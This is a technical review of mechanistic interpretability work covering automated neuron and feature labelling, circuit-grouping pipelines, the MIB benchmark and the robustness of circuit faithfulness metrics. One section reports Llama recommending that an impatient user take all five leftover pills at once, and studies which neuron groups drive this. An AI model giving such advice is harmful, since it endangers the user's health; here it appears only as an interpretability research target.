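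Cammarata also reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a newer model. He counts "neuron poles", apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable either. Cammarata describes his thesis as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

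Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less persuaded. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it is active alongside another neuron.

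Both objections also apply to circuits. Under a definition that allows offshoots, "capital cities" counts as a correct label for the invented neuron above if days of the week are considered a minor offshoot. Even a correct label for each neuron in a circuit may not explain what the neurons do together. Cammarata's result is more encouraging, because researchers have a better chance of interpreting circuits made of plain neurons if most neurons do have a recognizable main meaning.

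### Agents that test competing labels

The dobermann and the snail's shell are useful examples because they could have shown that the label was wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this kind of test. In its system, InterpAgent, one language-model agent looks for features related to a topic, another explains them, and a supervisor passes requests to the two agents.

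The explaining agent starts with one or more possible labels. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them all through the model. The system scores the label on seven metrics. Some test whether a language model can use the label to recognize texts that activate the feature, and others measure how far apart the activations are on the two sets of prompts. The agent looks at the metrics where a label scored worst, proposes revisions and tests again. If two labels with different meanings score about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

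One feature's original label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It missed informal French, the main thing that activated the feature, but the revised labels all mentioned it. A second feature responded to code and equations but also to medical research terms. No single label was best, so the agent flagged the feature.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original labels with labels from up to four rounds of revision. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent (1,600 features), 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro (300) and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet (60). The comparison favours revised labels in two ways, which weakens the evidence that revision helps. With four revised labels competing against one original, a revised label would come first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. The system also revises labels to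 improve their scores on the same seven metrics used to rank them. In the method's favour, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that improvements tend to appear in the first one or two rounds, when fewer revised labels are competing against the original.

The agent can also change a feature's activation to see whether the output changes, but by default this test does not count towards the ranking. The top-ranked label therefore describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is another multi-agent system. It targets neurons with several meanings, because explanations written in a single pass struggle to capture them.

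### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they do

Labels for single neurons still leave the reader with hundreds of descriptions, so someone also has to group the neurons into supernodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates both the grouping and the naming. It uses the team's earlier method to trace circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

ADAG does not group neurons by the texts that activate them most. For each neuron and each prompt, it calculates two lists of numbers. The input list estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output list estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token:

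input_i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output_j = m · ∂y_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the embedding of prompt token i, and y_j is the logit of candidate token j. The two lists together form an attribution profile. The profile can capture long-distance effects that a few words of surrounding text would not show. In tests on random neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

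Two neurons belong together if both their input lists and their output lists are similar. ADAG measures each similarity as a cosine, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two similarities, a and c, as a harmonic mean:

S = 2ac / (a + c)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6, then S = 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72. If they respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, with an output similarity of −0.5, then S = 0. An ordinary average would be 0.2, and the two neurons might end up in the same group, where their effects would partly cancel. ADAG averages S over all prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, then applies spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network of similarities into groups. The user chooses the number of groups.

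With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, essentially no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a common clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means, but they were not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to others, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

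To name a group, ADAG averages its members' profiles and adapts the method of Bills and colleagues. One language model describes the input side and another describes the output side. A model then predicts the actual values from each description, and for each side ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with those values. A further model combines the two descriptions into a short summary.

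Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert, using eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas question. The average input score was 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert, and the average output score was 0.812 for the language model and 0.648 for the expert. The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because ADAG picked the best of 20 attempts using the same score on which the two were compared. Another language model also did the scoring, and it may predict better from descriptions written by language models. The similar input scores therefore don't establish that the two are equally good.

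The team then ran the whole pipeline on the capital questions without human grouping. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the activations of a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas". Doing the same to the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels. Removing most other groups had little effect.

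### A harder test of the labels

How a model answers the Dallas question is already widely accepted, so it is easy to produce labels that merely sound right. ADAG's second test used a behaviour that nobody had explained. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that when an impatient user asks which pill to take next, Llama sometimes recommends taking all five leftover pills at once. Arora's team traced more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For each group, they set the activations to zero or doubled them, generated 50 answers to the original prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which were harmful. Without any change to the activations, 28% of answers were harmful.

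| Label of the group | Harmful answers when set to zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" group makes harmful answers much more common, as its label suggests. The group that responds to the word "ridiculous" also has a large effect, and across the prompt variants its attribution rises with the rate of harmful answers. These two groups are good evidence that ADAG can find neurons that matter for a behaviour nobody has studied by hand.

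The other labels are less accurate. Removing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made them rarer, but it doubled their share. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group handles following instructions in general, which its label does not suggest. Some removals also made the answers worse. Removing "pills safety redirect" raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. A user who trusted the labels without intervening on the groups would have misunderstood several of them.

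### Asking a language model to do the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, try a much simpler approach, using GPT-5 mini for every step. They generate graphs for Gemma-2 2B with circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders. For each feature, GPT-5 mini sees five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most, and writes a description. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

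1. It reads the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposes named supernodes and assigns features to them.
2. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time. It can add each one to an existing supernode, leave it out or, in rare cases, create a new supernode.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

The model also receives the prompt, so it can adjust how finely it groups features. On the Dallas question, it might merge features for neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate. A graph with 40–80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

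The team compared its groups with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. In the feature test, a language model reads a supernode's description and has to pick out the one feature that belongs to it from ten feature descriptions. In the text test, the model has to pick out the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the supernode.

| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
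|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The pipeline's lead on the feature test probably overstates its quality. The pipeline groups features by comparing their written descriptions, and the test is based on matching the same kind of descriptions. The test's wrong options also come from ungrouped features. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the features they left out are likely to include some that are closely related to a supernode and hard to tell apart from its members. The pipeline's groups and the human ones score about equally on the text test, which depends less on the wording of the feature descriptions. Patel and colleagues claim only that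 their groups are as interpretable as human ones, or slightly more so.

Interpretable groups might not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so the team also wrote 100 questions with a known intermediate step, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Suppressing the state and country supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with human groups, although the questions all have the same simple structure.

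Automatic annotation also makes it possible to look for behaviours nobody has thought to study. The team annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was, and read the top ten. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Supernodes about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The team takes this as a sign that the model was planning ahead, but one graph is not enough to confirm it.

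### Grouping by responses to new prompts

Probe prompting, which Birardi and Paulo first published in November 2025, uses a language model to write test prompts and then groups features by fixed rules. For the Dallas question, the language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each feature activates and assigns it one of four roles. A feature that always peaks on the same meaningful word detects that word, while one that peaks on several related words detects a concept. A feature with diffuse activity represents a relationship. If a feature in the later half of the network peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin", the program names it "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and a user can trace every assignment to a rule.

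On the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes, whereas the published human annotation has 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features of another state, amplifying those of Texas and checking whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Texas groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Both versions used automatic groups for the other states, because no human annotations existed for those states.

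The test allowed several attempts per state, with different combinations of supernodes and different strengths, so 40 out of 49 is a best case. But the random features had the same number of attempts, so the extra attempts cannot explain the difference. On other topics, swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs on questions about book authors, 42% on company founders and 19% on painters' first names.

### Information the labels leave out

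Patel and colleagues call their own pipeline naive because it ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the flow of influence from one feature to the next. Two features described as "Texas" can therefore end up in one supernode even if one retrieves the state at the word "Dallas" and the other acts on it at the end of the sentence. The pipeline also does not trace backwards from the output or read each feature in light of its neighbours, as human researchers usually do. On arithmetic questions its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The team tested only one model and one annotator, on a limited set of tasks.

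The other two pipelines use some of this information. Probe prompting uses a feature's position and, for "Say" features, its layer. ADAG traces influence from the prompt to each neuron and from each neuron to the output, but its grouping does not use the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest adding information about how neurons affect attention, which their profiles leave out, and the results of changing each group's activations. The pill experiment suggests that these results would be particularly useful for naming, because the team discovered what the groups did only after ADAG had labeled them.

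## MIB: a shared benchmark for circuit-finding methods

The developers of these methods chose their own tasks and measures for testing them, and their results often conflict. For example, EAP mostly beat ACDC when Syed and colleagues compared the methods' circuits with ones found manually, but did much worse than ACDC when Bhaskar and colleagues measured KL divergence on IOI. A benchmark gives everyone the same tasks, models and measures. It normally also has an answer key, but nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model. Manual circuits are an imperfect substitute, as Conmy and colleagues warned.

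Because the true circuits in language models are generally unknown, researchers can test circuit-finding methods in two ways. They can build a model around a circuit they already know, or they can measure how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour without checking whether it is the true one. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses the second approach but includes one model with a known circuit.

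### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the compiler behind the two tiny models in the ACDC tests, turns a short program into a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, arranges the parts in layers and writes out the weights without training.

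For example, one program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x", the compiled model works in two steps:

1. An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. The second MLP and second attention layer do nothing and are there only because the two layer types must alternate, so the circuit is known with certainty.

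These compiled models are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the compiled models' weights and activations are zero and that no features share dimensions. Results on them may not carry over to trained models. For instance, patching with zeros helped ACDC on the compiled models but hurt it on the language tasks. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues object that the unused components still output zero.

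### Training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues use gradient descent to train a transformer to carry out a chosen circuit. They build on an existing technique, interchange intervention training, which assigns each node of the circuit to a part of the transformer. At each training step, they take two inputs and replace a node's value on one input with its value on the other, in both the circuit and the transformer. They then penalize any difference between the circuit's output and the transformer's.

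The technique never replaces the parts of the transformer that have no assigned node, so it can miss their effect on the output. Suppose the circuit has one node, which computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds up three parts: A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x and C outputs −x. Only A has an assigned node. On the input x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing A with its value at x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the circuit, so the transformer passes. But replacing B in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output although it is not in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also replaces unassigned parts such as B during training and penalizes any change in the output.

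InterpBench is a collection of 86 models, of which 85 follow circuits from RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. To check how realistic these models are, the researchers trained ordinary models on the same tasks without prescribing a circuit. They then removed the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and compared the loss of accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the InterpBench models behaved more like the ordinary models than the Tracr-compiled models did. This is good evidence that InterpBench improves on Tracr, but the ordinary models were also small and did only one task each.

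The team then used 16 of the models to compare discovery methods. ACDC clearly beat node-level Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison of the two, on five reference circuits, was less conclusive. EAP did poorly, but EAP with integrated gradients was a strong competitor to ACDC.

### MIB's tasks and models

MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods that find circuits, and the variable track tests methods that find where a model represents a particular concept. Both use four open language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks, two of which (IOI and arithmetic) researchers had already studied extensively.

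| Task | Example | Corrupted prompt | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | a sentence that introduces Nick and John and ends with "Nick offered a nail to" | "Bob offered" instead of "Nick offered" | all four |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | different numbers | Llama |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four options | options in another order or with other letters | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
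| ARC (school science) | "How does a tiger get stripes?" with four options | same as for multiple choice | Gemma, Llama (easy); Llama (challenge) |

MIB tests a model on a task only if the model does the task reasonably well. GPT-2 Small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it appears only in IOI. Gemma and Qwen are left out of the arithmetic task because they split numbers into digits, so their answers often have more than one token. Eleven combinations of model and task remain.

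The benchmark pairs each clean prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, because the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines the task. When the corrupted IOI prompt contains a third name, as above, the circuit has to include the parts that detect the repeated name. Each task has training and validation prompts, a public test set, and a private test set that developers can use only by uploading their circuits to an online leaderboard. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

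### Scoring circuits at many sizes

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that does no better than the fully patched model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the model, 0.5 with everything patched and 3.3 for the circuit, then f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

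A method can usually produce circuits of any size, and comparing two methods at a single size could favour either. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and combines the results into two scores. With C_k as the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, these are:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and the benchmark approximates them by joining the measured points with straight lines. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both.

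The two scores can rank methods differently. Suppose two methods have the following faithfulness values, with four sizes instead of ten:

| Method | 0% of edges | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The CPR of method A is the sum of each stretch's average height times its width: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.34. Method A has the better CPR because its circuits outperform the full model, perhaps by leaving out parts like the negative name movers. Method B has the better CMD because its circuits are closer to the full model. A high CPR can therefore be a warning sign for someone who wants to explain the model.

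A method can do well on both CPR and CMD because MIB builds separate circuits for each. It builds CPR circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores and CMD circuits from those with the largest absolute scores, which keeps edges that work against the right answer.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50–100% of the edges cover half of the range, while those with less than 2% cover only a fiftieth. Yet Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and people can hardly interpret much larger ones. A method whose circuits achieved nothing with up to half of the edges would still have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last point is always the full model. Randomly chosen circuits score close to these values.

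MIB measures circuit size in edges so that circuits made of different units can be compared. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges, and a fraction of the dimensions in its output vector counts as the same fraction of those edges. For example, a quarter of the output dimensions of a node with 80 outgoing edges counts as 20 edges.

### Results of the circuit track

The table gives public test scores for the three of the eleven combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run nearly every method. Every search in the table that patches activations replaces them with corrupted activations.

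| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, multiple choice | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Learned edge masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
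| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, Hanna and colleagues' version, had the best average on both scores. UGS, which learns masks much as Edge Pruning does, was competitive on CMD. Its CPR on IOI was weaker, which is unsurprising because it trains its masks to preserve the model's behaviour. The information flow routes method uses no patching and includes an edge if one node's output resembles the next node's input. It was usually better than chance but well behind the attribution methods.

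Exact patching measures the effects that the attribution methods only estimate, but it performed best only on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their runs used too few examples because the method is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, so it can miss how edges work together. Mueller and colleagues excluded any run that would take more than a week, and UGS did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models. As a result, the comparison on Gemma and Llama is mostly between attribution methods.

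Circuits made of nodes generally did worse than circuits made of edges. Much of the gap comes from the counting rule, which counts all of a node's outgoing edges even if the task needs only one. However, on multiple choice, node attribution with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87).

The scores also favour searches that patch with corrupted activations, because MIB tests every circuit that way. On GPT-2 and IOI, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with corrupted activations and 0.29 with averages.

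### Sparse autoencoder features against neurons

The variable track tests claims such as "this part of the model stores the digit to carry". Developers submit a location in the model, a way of dividing the activations there into features, and the features they think hold the variable. The benchmark then changes only those features and checks the model's answer.

Adding 17 and 25 carries a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If certain features store the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these swaps that give the predicted answer. Some swaps should change nothing, so a method cannot do well by copying everything. This track also uses RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

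Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activations by training directly on these swaps. The other methods start from existing units and learn only which ones to swap. These results are for Gemma-2, averaged over layers:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
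| Language of a city | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Position of the right option | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Letter of the right option | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

SAE features were no better than neurons on any of these variables. No method worked for the carry variable, and Mueller and colleagues think the models may not contain one. DAS usually did best, but it is the only method that learns its features from the target variable.

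The result applies less to the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues traced, because "neuron" in this test means one entry of any activation vector, here mostly the residual stream. The test also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, since whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its old value during a swap. It doesn't measure whether a person can understand the units, which is the main reason for using SAEs. But the result does weaken the assumption that a dictionary of features will separate the concepts a researcher cares about better than the raw activations do.

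### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the variable track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) at the Technion kept the scores from EAP-IG but made three changes to how they select edges from them.

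The first was to drop edges with unstable scores. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges had positive scores on some samples of the data and negative scores on others. The team resampled the training prompts ten times, scored each edge on every sample and calculated the confidence interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

where μ is the edge's average score and σ the standard deviation. With an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.067. It includes zero, so the team would drop the edge.

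The team also reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help the model produce the right answer. If the circuit has room for 100 edges and the share is 0.6, the 60 edges with the highest positive scores go in first, and the remaining edges with the largest absolute scores fill the other 40 places.

Finally, the team replaced the usual greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. Greedy search starts at the output and keeps adding the highest-scoring edge that touches the circuit so far. Suppose a circuit can have only two edges, and the scores are 0.5 for A → output, 0.4 for B → output, 0.1 for input → A and 0.6 for input → B. Greedy search picks the two edges into the output, which leaves the input unconnected. Integer programming picks input → B and B → output, which connect the input to the output and have a total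 score of 1.0.

On the public test sets, the team's chosen combinations beat greedy search on four of six model–task pairs for each score, mostly by small margins. Dropping unstable edges helped CPR most, improving it on all six pairs in validation, but it often made CMD much worse. Integer programming found edge sets with much higher total attribution scores, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores differ from the edges' true importance, which limits what better selection can achieve. Integer programming also becomes very slow on large graphs, and the share of positive edges has to be tuned for each task.

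Baseline scores differed by more than some of these gains. For GPT-2 on IOI, the team's greedy run of EAP-IG scored a CPR of 2.490 on the public test, and their method scored 2.506. Mueller and colleagues report 1.85 for EAP-IG on the same test, possibly because they mostly took the highest-scoring edges without a greedy search. On the private test, the Technion entry scored 1.89, the same as EAP-IG in Mueller and colleagues' results.

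*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich, 2025) combined existing methods instead. The team used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning, then averaged the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. On the private test, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. The averages cover only three model–task pairs, and the team could not exactly reproduce the published baseline scores on the public test.

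The remaining circuit entry scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. They did not compare computing time, and most entries covered only some of the models.

In the variable track, both entries added nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama, they identified a city's country correctly in 70% of swaps, compared with 58% for ordinary DAS. But a flexible enough function can learn a variable that the model does not contain, and Arad and colleagues call for more checks before treating the gain as real. The leaderboard is still open to new entries.

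### How much a high rank shows

The discovery methods rank differently on MIB's one model with a known circuit than on the language models. Mueller and colleagues trained this model on IOI with the InterpBench method and scored each discovery method by AUC, as Conmy and colleagues had done. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81. The version with blended inputs, which led on the language models, scored 0.71, the same as information flow routes and slightly below plain EAP (0.73). Exact patching scored 0.28, below random selection (0.44).

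One explanation is that a method can be good at reproducing a model's behaviour without being good at finding the right edges, so a high CPR or CMD rank is weak evidence that it finds them. Another is that the trained-in circuit is unlike natural ones. The model has only 24 attention heads and does one task, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that one-task models have too few features to show superposition. Results from a single model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

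The tasks are also narrow. The circuit track scores one token after a short prompt, which suits the logit difference but excludes behaviours that take several sentences, such as Llama's dangerous advice about pills. The multiple-choice test sets have only 50 prompts each, so small differences in their results mean little. Mueller and colleagues respond that any set of models and tasks will be incomplete, and they plan to keep extending the benchmark. They included ARC because developers use it to evaluate real models, and they know of no earlier study that intervened on a model's components while it answered ARC questions.

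The MIB paper acknowledges that separating its two tracks is artificial, because better features might lead to better circuits. The circuit track compares circuits made of edges, nodes or parts of nodes, but its baselines do not include circuits of SAE or transcoder features like those circuit-tracer produces.

Completeness is harder to add to the benchmark. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour while omitting backup heads, and neither CPR nor CMD would detect the omission. Some researchers test for missing parts by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Mueller and colleagues consider this test unreliable because removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance. The AUC on the model with a known circuit penalizes missing edges, but MIB has no automatic completeness score for the four language models.

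## Repeat tests: whether the circuits found are stable and specific

MIB fixes the prompts and the type of ablation to compare methods on equal terms. Someone who wants to rely on a circuit also needs to know whether other reasonable choices would give a different score or a different circuit. If they would, the result may reflect the experiment as much as the model. Since 2024, several groups have varied these choices for circuits found by hand and by software.

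### What replaces the removed parts

Researchers score a circuit by removing everything outside it, which they can do in many ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to remove nodes or edges, what to put in place of a removed activation, which token positions to cover, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

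An invented example shows how much the replacement value can matter. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4.0 on a clean prompt. A head in the circuit contributes 3.0 of this, but only while component B, outside the circuit, sends it a constant signal that a name comes next. Component C, also outside the circuit, contributes 1.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 0 on average over many prompts.

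| Replacement for B and C | Head in the circuit | Component C | Logit difference | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Averages | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Values from the corrupted prompt | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A researcher who requires 70% would accept this circuit when testing with averages. They would reject it when testing with corrupted values, because C then pushes towards the wrong answer, or with zeros, because the head loses the signal it needs from B. The right choice depends on the research question. Miller and colleagues suggest zeros for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages for someone who takes that part for granted.

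They then retested the manual IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their score of 87% by replacing nodes with averages and treating each token position separately. The score fell when the team used corrupted values instead of averages, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. It also fell when they did not distinguish between token positions, and rose substantially when they removed edges instead of nodes. Removing edges at specific positions, the test closest to the original claim about the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model.

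A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05 = 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, which gave lower scores on IOI too. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

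Two other manual circuits were sensitive to these choices. One, in Pythia 2.8B, names the sport that a famous athlete plays. It did far better with averages than with corrupted values, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. The corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport, so the replaced parts supply evidence for a wrong answer.

The choice of ablation can also determine which edges belong in the reference circuit. In the compiled model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in the corrupted prompts. The circuit therefore needs this edge when ablation uses zeros but not when it uses corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in the reference circuit but searched with corrupted values. Miller's team changed the reference circuit to match the search and had ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all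 work on edges. All three methods then recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, so their low AUCs on these models in the ACDC paper came largely from the design of that comparison.

### Formal tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score does not come with a threshold for deciding whether a circuit is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three expectations about circuits into pass-or-fail statistical tests.

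The equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. If Δ is the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's, the circuit passes unless the data contradict

| P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < 0.1

This means the circuit should beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest can pass.

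The independence test checks whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit by removing the circuit and scoring the rest of the model. If the rest contains no information about the task, its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores across prompts.

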